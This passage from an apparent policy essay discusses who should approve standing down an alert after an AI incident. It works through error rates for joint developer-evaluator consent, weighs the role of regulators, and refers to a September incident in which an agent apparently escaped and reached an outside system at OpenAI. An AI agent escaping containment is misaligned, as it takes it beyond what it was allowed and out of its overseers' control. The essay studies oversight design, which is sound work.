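Joint consent requires both the developer and the evaluators to agree before an alert is stood down. Suppose each would wrongly approve 20 per cent of dangerous resets. If their mistakes are independent, both approve only 4 per cent. But if half of the developer's mistakes come from faulty logs that also mislead the evaluators, both approve about 11 per cent. Evaluators should therefore collect some evidence of their own, for example by attacking the repaired system. Joint consent also delays more safe resets. If each side wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them, and these mistakes are independent, at least one side refuses 19 per cent.

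Of these bodies, only a regulator can make a company wait without its agreement. The American agencies that Mehta would use for incident reports have no mandate to enforce such a wait. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it, but this power suits released products better than internal training runs. For now, a regulator would be most useful when an incident has caused serious harm outside the company or when the developer and the evaluators cannot agree.

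A sensible rule would let developers reset minor alerts themselves and publish the evidence afterwards, but require joint consent once an agent had reached an outside system or a safety mechanism had failed. The September escape met both conditions, and an evaluator already on site could have repeated some of OpenAI's tests during the 11-day pause.

The developer could still lower its own alert state as long as the remaining precautions ruled out the original danger, as OpenAI tried to ensure by keeping its models offline. Other parties' consent would matter more when the developer wants to restore internet access. OpenAI plans to restore it when improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that the company has not said what those improvements would be.
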